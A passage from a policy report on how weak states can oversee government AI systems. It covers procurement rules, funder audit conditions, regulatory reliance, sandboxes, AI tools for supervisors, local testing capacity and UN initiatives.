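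Overseeing frontier models and overseeing the systems already used in weak states compete for scarce people and money, although less than it first appears. A dozen officials in Bangladesh could do very little about what OpenAI trains, but they could find out whether a welfare system is rejecting the wrong people. The staff of the British institute are better placed to influence OpenAI than to check that welfare system. This division of labour makes sense as long as the states that host frontier developers oversee them, which weak states cannot force them to do.

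Open-weight models are the hardest point to settle. A ministry can run one cheaply on its own computers, which keeps citizens' data in the country, and no foreign company can withdraw it. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the hack, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that open defensive tools can protect millions of others, according to The Next Web. A critic in the same article replies that hospitals can't adapt within a week, as ransomware gangs can. Both points apply especially to weak states, which have the most to gain from cheap models and are least able to defend themselves against people who misuse them.

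## Ways to narrow the gap

A weak state has little say over what frontier developers train, but it can change which systems it buys, what it accepts from funders and how it checks decisions. Each of the six remedies in the table helps with some of the ways a system can outmatch its overseer but does little about the others.

| Remedy | Helps mainly with | Does little about |
|---|---|---|
| Buying only what an agency can govern | Power over the vendor, and understanding, because the system is simpler | Volume, and systems the agency didn't buy |
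| Conditions on grants and loans | Access, and understanding of the system examined | Volume, and power to have faults fixed |
| Sharing or borrowing oversight | Understanding and volume | Power, unless countries also enforce together |
| Supervised trials | Understanding, and access while the trial lasts | Volume and power |
| AI tools for overseers | Volume | Access and power |
| Local testing and auditing | Understanding | Access and power |

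An office should start with whatever it lacks most. In the worked example of two offices, the weak one corrected 25 of its 2,000 monthly errors. It would correct 40 with the strong office's judgment, 45 with the strong office's authority, and 250 if its reviewers saw as large a share of the errors as the strong office's reviewers do. It therefore needs help with volume first, while a city whose vendor won't release test results needs access.

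### Buying only what an agency can govern

The World Bank's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), this year's World Development Report, matches the kind of AI an agency should take on to its data, skills and capacity for oversight:

- An agency with some paper records and weak oversight should use general-purpose tools for low-risk work such as drafting, or buy a proven product for one task.
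- An agency with working digital systems and some capacity for oversight can adapt an outside model to its own data.
- Building a complex model from scratch makes sense only for a few strategic uses, in agencies with advanced skills and strong controls.

This approach matches a system's role to each agency's capacity for oversight separately, because a tax authority usually has better data than a local services office in the same country. It narrows the gap by limiting the system. It doesn't strengthen the overseer, but it keeps the agency from relying on a system before it can check that system's work.

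The contract should let the agency change vendors. The World Bank wants the government to own the records that build up as staff use a system, including their corrections and settings, and to have them in a format that another vendor can read. It advises against exclusive deals and wants agencies to keep the right to put the work out to tender again. For high-stakes uses such as deciding who gets benefits, the agency should be able to replace the model without rebuilding the rest of the system.

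These terms give the agency some power over the vendor, which has more reason to fix a fault if its customer can leave. But they have to apply early, because a free pilot or a donor's package can tie an agency to a vendor before anyone signs a formal contract. Donated software reached some American cities in a similar way, without a purchasing review.

A growing number of trade agreements limit when governments can demand source code, which can also weaken an agency's position. The World Bank therefore advises negotiators to exempt public purchasing and law enforcement from these limits. The African Continental Free Trade Area's protocol on digital trade already lets regulators inspect algorithms when the public interest requires it.

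Contract terms are easy to write, but someone has to use them. The World Bank recommends a small permanent team, paid from a regular budget, that can judge vendors' claims. It cites studies in which one in six information technology projects cost about three times as much as planned. It also reports a view among experienced practitioners that governments could get 85% of what they need for 10% of the usual cost by starting small. The overrun figure is not specific to AI and the practitioners' estimate is a rule of thumb, so neither shows that careful matching reduces harm to citizens.

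Singapore's SEA-LION project, for example, set out to train language models for Southeast Asia from scratch, then switched to adapting open models as these improved. The early investment had been small enough to allow the switch.

The main difficulty is judging whether an agency is ready to use an AI system. Telangana's databases might well have made the state look ready for Samagra Vedika, although it was weak at checking individual decisions. A better test would be to give an agency's reviewers a sample of cases with planted errors before the agency buys a system. If they miss most of the errors, the agency isn't ready, however good its databases are. Ministers may not welcome that result, because a national AI model attracts more attention than a well-trained review team.

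### Conditions on grants and loans

Galdon Clavell and Magaard want everyone who funds AI in the Global South to write five commitments into their agreements:

1. Independent evaluators examine the system from design through use, in proportion to its power over people, and the deployment budget pays for it.
2. They measure what happens to people as well as how the model performs, with help from affected communities and local experts.
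3. Funders add AI to the risk checks and programme evaluations they already run.
4. The agreement requires publication before anyone knows the findings.
5. Funders spend on tools and data that work with any company's model.

The fourth commitment would have made the child-welfare audit public. Mandatory registration of medical trials is a close precedent for it, because researchers have to register a trial before they know whether the treatment works. Registration is a looser precedent for the first commitment, because evaluating an AI system takes money and skilled people, while registering a trial means filling in a form.

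Funders could pay for audits with a small share of the estimated $350 million to $600 million a year they already spend on AI for development. If an audit cost $100,000, a figure invented for illustration, 1% of that spending would pay for 35 to 60 audits a year, more than the Global South has published in the past decade.

Funders can also enforce such rules. Research funders required free public access to the papers they had paid for, and compliance rose above 80% once they tied grant payments to it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard also point to the Equator Principles, under which banks have required borrowers since 2003 to assess a project's environmental and social effects. They credit these rules with helping to create a profession of assessors in developing countries.

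Newer funders have not followed this example. Current AI, which began in 2025 with $400 million, and Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations that has pledged $500 million, both promise AI in the public interest. Galdon Clavell and Magaard are not aware of either funder requiring independent evaluation of the systems people use.

Conditions on grants and loans apply only to projects that need outside money, and a government that dislikes a lender's terms may find another lender. The same conditions would work in a national budget or a purchasing contract, but the government would have to impose them on itself.

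None of the five commitments explicitly requires anyone to fix what the evaluators find. A funder could withhold the last payment until the agency has responded to each serious finding. That would provide some of the missing enforcement power, though the agency would still need staff to make the changes.

### Sharing or borrowing oversight

Few countries can afford AI experts in every regulator. The World Bank suggests a shared hub instead, so that a bank supervisor and a health inspector could consult the same statistician. This uses scarce skills well, but regulators may soon have to wait for help.

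Countries can also pool their buying power, because a vendor that would ignore one small ministry might change its product for a group of twenty. Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, does this for vaccines by combining demand from many poorer countries. The World Bank thinks governments could jointly promise to buy AI tools that meet common standards, including allowing outside audits.

Regional bodies have so far mostly produced declarations. Seventeen Latin American and Caribbean countries signed one in August 2024, and 49 African countries and the African Union endorsed another in April 2025. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes the African Union's AI strategy as non-binding guidance that could lead to a binding agreement. A regulator in Lusaka can cite these documents, but they don't provide it with staff to inspect a bank.

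More than 130 data protection authorities belong to the Global Privacy Assembly, and the first meeting of its enforcement group led to a joint Australian and British investigation of Clearview AI. Two regulators can divide the work of gathering evidence, but collecting a penalty from a company abroad is harder, as Italy found with Clearview.

A small regulator can also give weight to an assessment by another regulator it trusts, while still making its own decision and answering for it. The World Health Organization (WHO) endorses this practice for medicines and calls it "reliance". If a trusted foreign assessment cut each review from ten days to two, the dozen officials imagined for Bangladesh could complete 1,320 reviews a year instead of 264.

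A regulator that already accepts foreign approvals of medical devices can do the same for medical AI if the law treats medical software as a device. Countries also use outside evaluations less formally. For example, WHO recommends software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis, so each health ministry does not have to assess the whole method itself.

Reliance works less well for AI than for medicines, however. A tablet contains the same drug in Boston and Kano, but a model's accuracy can change with the patients, the equipment and the language of the notes. For example, the value of the tuberculosis software differed between Maharashtra and the Nigerian screening camps. A regulator could accept the foreign evidence on how the software works and spend its own time testing it locally.

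A country that relied on another country's regulator would also inherit that regulator's weaknesses. The US Food and Drug Administration is an obvious choice, but it has many AI devices to oversee and fewer staff than before. If many countries relied on it, a fault its reviewers missed could reach patients in all of them.

### Supervised trials

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with exemptions from particular rules. Britain's financial regulator opened the first in 2015. By February 2025 there were over 60 sandboxes related to AI, data and technology, according to the OECD.

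*Regulatory Sandboxes for AI in the Majority World* compares six sandboxes, in Brazil, Colombia, Mauritius, Mexico, Rwanda and Thailand. It argues that they are valuable mainly for what regulators learn, rather than for how much innovation they produce. The clearest result came from Colombia, where the sandbox explored how companies could build privacy into AI products from the start. It helped lead to the country's first official guidelines on data protection and AI, in 2024, which call for better anonymisation and for developers to document how they designed a system.

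Brazil's data protection authority wanted companies to explain their algorithms but recognised that trade secrets would often prevent this, so even a sandbox may not provide full access. The study relies on public documents, and some of the six sandboxes it covers were still plans, so it is better evidence of what regulators hoped to learn than of what they learned.

The usual cost estimate for sandboxes comes from finance. *Running a Sandbox May Cost Over $1M, Survey Shows*, from CGAP, a partnership that works on financial services for poor people, describes a 2019 survey of sandboxes and similar schemes. The survey received 31 responses from regulators in 28 countries. Budgets ran from $25,000 to over $1 million, and staffing from one to 25 full-time employees. Some budgets included salaries and others did not, so the true range may be narrower.

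A small regulator can't fund or staff a sandbox at the top of that range. A million dollars is about 15% of what Kenya's data protection office had in the year to June 2025, and 25 people is twice the number of staff forecast for Bangladesh's new authority. AI sandboxes may also need more coordination than financial ones, because a single product can fall under several regulators. CGAP advises regulators to consider first whether they need a sandbox, since most new products don't need this much testing.

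The benefits of regulatory sandboxes are hard to measure. CGAP found little quantitative evidence that sandboxes substantially change regulation, though a trial in Malaysia may have informed new rules for checking customers' identities online.

The World Bank warns that companies can shape the rules if supervisors are passive. In a sandbox, the company usually has the engineers and the data, and its own view of which rules hinder it. A regulator with little technical knowledge may come to share that view.

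Companies already know far more than the regulator, so refusing to hold sandbox trials would not remove their advantage. A regulator can reduce the risk by publishing the results and including consumer groups in the trial. Because sandboxes are voluntary, a vendor that refuses to show its source code is unlikely to apply, and the regulator may learn the most about the companies it is least worried about.

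### AI tools for overseers

If overseers have too many cases to read, AI can help them read faster. Brazil's Supreme Federal Court uses an AI tool to judge whether an appeal raises a question of general importance. According to the World Bank, the tool takes five seconds, while a civil servant used to take 40 minutes. That is 480 times as fast if nobody checks the answer. If a clerk spent five minutes checking each one, the court would still screen appeals about eight times as fast as before.

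Tax authorities were early users of AI, and in several countries they have used it on past returns to find compliance risks that manual audits had missed. They can measure the software's errors because later audits show whether many of their suspicions were right. A welfare office that cancels a card without a visit doesn't learn whether the cancellation was a mistake.

AI can also make old records usable. In one study, language models turned large printed tables into data at a fiftieth of the cost of outsourcing, and the share of tables with structural errors fell from 61.4% to 0.35%. Better records would make decisions easier to check.

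Financial supervisors have made less progress. Few of those in emerging and developing economies have moved beyond pilot projects, and those that have don't necessarily catch more misconduct.

Some of the most useful tools need no AI. The World Bank recommends that a system record the share of cases it flags, alert staff when that share changes sharply, and pick random cases for people to review. In Telangana, a simple chart of cancellations by district might have prompted someone to ask questions, and random field visits could have shown how many were wrong.

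Using AI in supervision creates another system to oversee. Samagra Vedika was itself a tool for checking claims, and officials often sided with it. A regulator that can't judge a bank's model may also be unable to judge its own. If the regulator and the bank use models from the same company, both may miss the same fault.

Subsidised access to AI can make programmes dependent on a vendor. In May 2026 the AI company Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a $200 million partnership that offers programmes in poorer countries grants, technical support and credits for using Anthropic's model. Galdon Clavell and Magaard welcome the ambition but warn that many services could come to depend on one company's model while that company also writes the tests. They also ask what happens when the subsidised access ends.

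Free testing software partly solves this problem. The UK AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, and a Singaporean foundation publishes Project Moonshot. Both automate parts of an evaluation, and a regulator can use them without buying a vendor's testing product. The regulator still needs someone who can choose the right questions and interpret the results.

### Building the skills locally

In *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a 2026 brief for the non-profit Partnership on AI, Dias proposes that developing countries build up their own testers and auditors. She interviewed 20 practitioners in Asia, Africa and Latin America. Under her plan, each country would first assess which AI risks matter most to it, rather than copy another country's list. It would then choose methods to test for those risks, pay for skills and computing, set criteria for good work, and cooperate with other countries.

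Evaluators need local knowledge to test language models for bias. One widely used test covers age, race, religion and several other characteristics, but not caste, so a model could do well on it without being checked for one of India's main forms of discrimination. To adapt the test, Indian evaluators checked the existing questions, added new ones, translated them into seven languages and had people verify the translations. They also had to devise new measures before they could begin testing.

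Large evaluations are expensive. Researchers at Stanford University tested 30 models in 42 scenarios, which took $38,001 for access to closed models and an estimated 19,500 hours of specialised computing for open ones. A ministry checking whether one chatbot gives pensioners the right advice would need far less, but public budgets are small. Dias puts initial funding for AI trust and safety at about $2 million in India and $7 million in Brazil, compared with $65 million for the British institute in 2025.

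Where testing a system is too difficult, Dias suggests starting with the organisation that runs it. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, for example, sets out how an organisation should manage AI risks. Galdon Clavell and Magaard object that certification under this standard covers procedures and documents, not how any particular system behaves. Their objection is strong, because a welfare department could earn the certificate while its software rejected the wrong families, which would be a new form of isomorphic mimicry. The standard may still help where nobody knows who is responsible for a system, as with the farming advice service in Kenya and Bihar.

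Training officials is cheaper than testing AI systems, but it doesn't necessarily improve oversight. AI Safety Asia has run two- and four-day courses for Indonesian officials. In a randomised trial in Pakistan, deputy ministers who received AI training became more supportive of using AI in policy and more likely to fund digitalisation, and their untrained subordinates also became more supportive. These effects were on enthusiasm for AI rather than the ability to check it. A government that trains its leaders first may therefore buy more systems before it has anyone to review them.

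Trained people may also leave for better-paid jobs abroad. Skilled auditors can't make a foreign company open its system. Dias notes that the EU's AI rules drew tariff threats, and that most developing countries are less able to withstand such pressure.

### What the United Nations offers

The United Nations (UN) gives poorer countries a place in discussions that have often excluded them. An analysis of seven AI governance initiatives outside the UN found that 118 countries, most of them developing, took part in none. The UN held its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, and its scientific panel of 40 experts published a preliminary report the same month. The panel warned that governments need evidence before they act, but may be too late if they wait for it. Regulators can use such a report to decide what to check for, but they still have to check AI systems themselves.

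Other UN work is closer to daily practice. Microsoft and the UN's development programme in Kenya created a centre to train people in digital and AI skills, which is useful, but Microsoft also sells AI. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, has issued guidelines for AI in courts, which Colombia was the first country to apply. It has also helped produce a handbook on testing AI by trying to make it misbehave. These efforts improve understanding, but they don't pay for inspectors or give regulators access to companies' models.

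The UN's planned Global Fund for AI could provide more. It is meant to bring every country up to a minimum level of skills, computing power, data and models. Dias described it in 2026 as still being launched, and argued that testing and auditing should be a core part of its work. Computing power and models help a ministry deploy AI whether or not anyone can check the results, so if the fund pays only for those, it could widen the gap in the countries it is meant to help.
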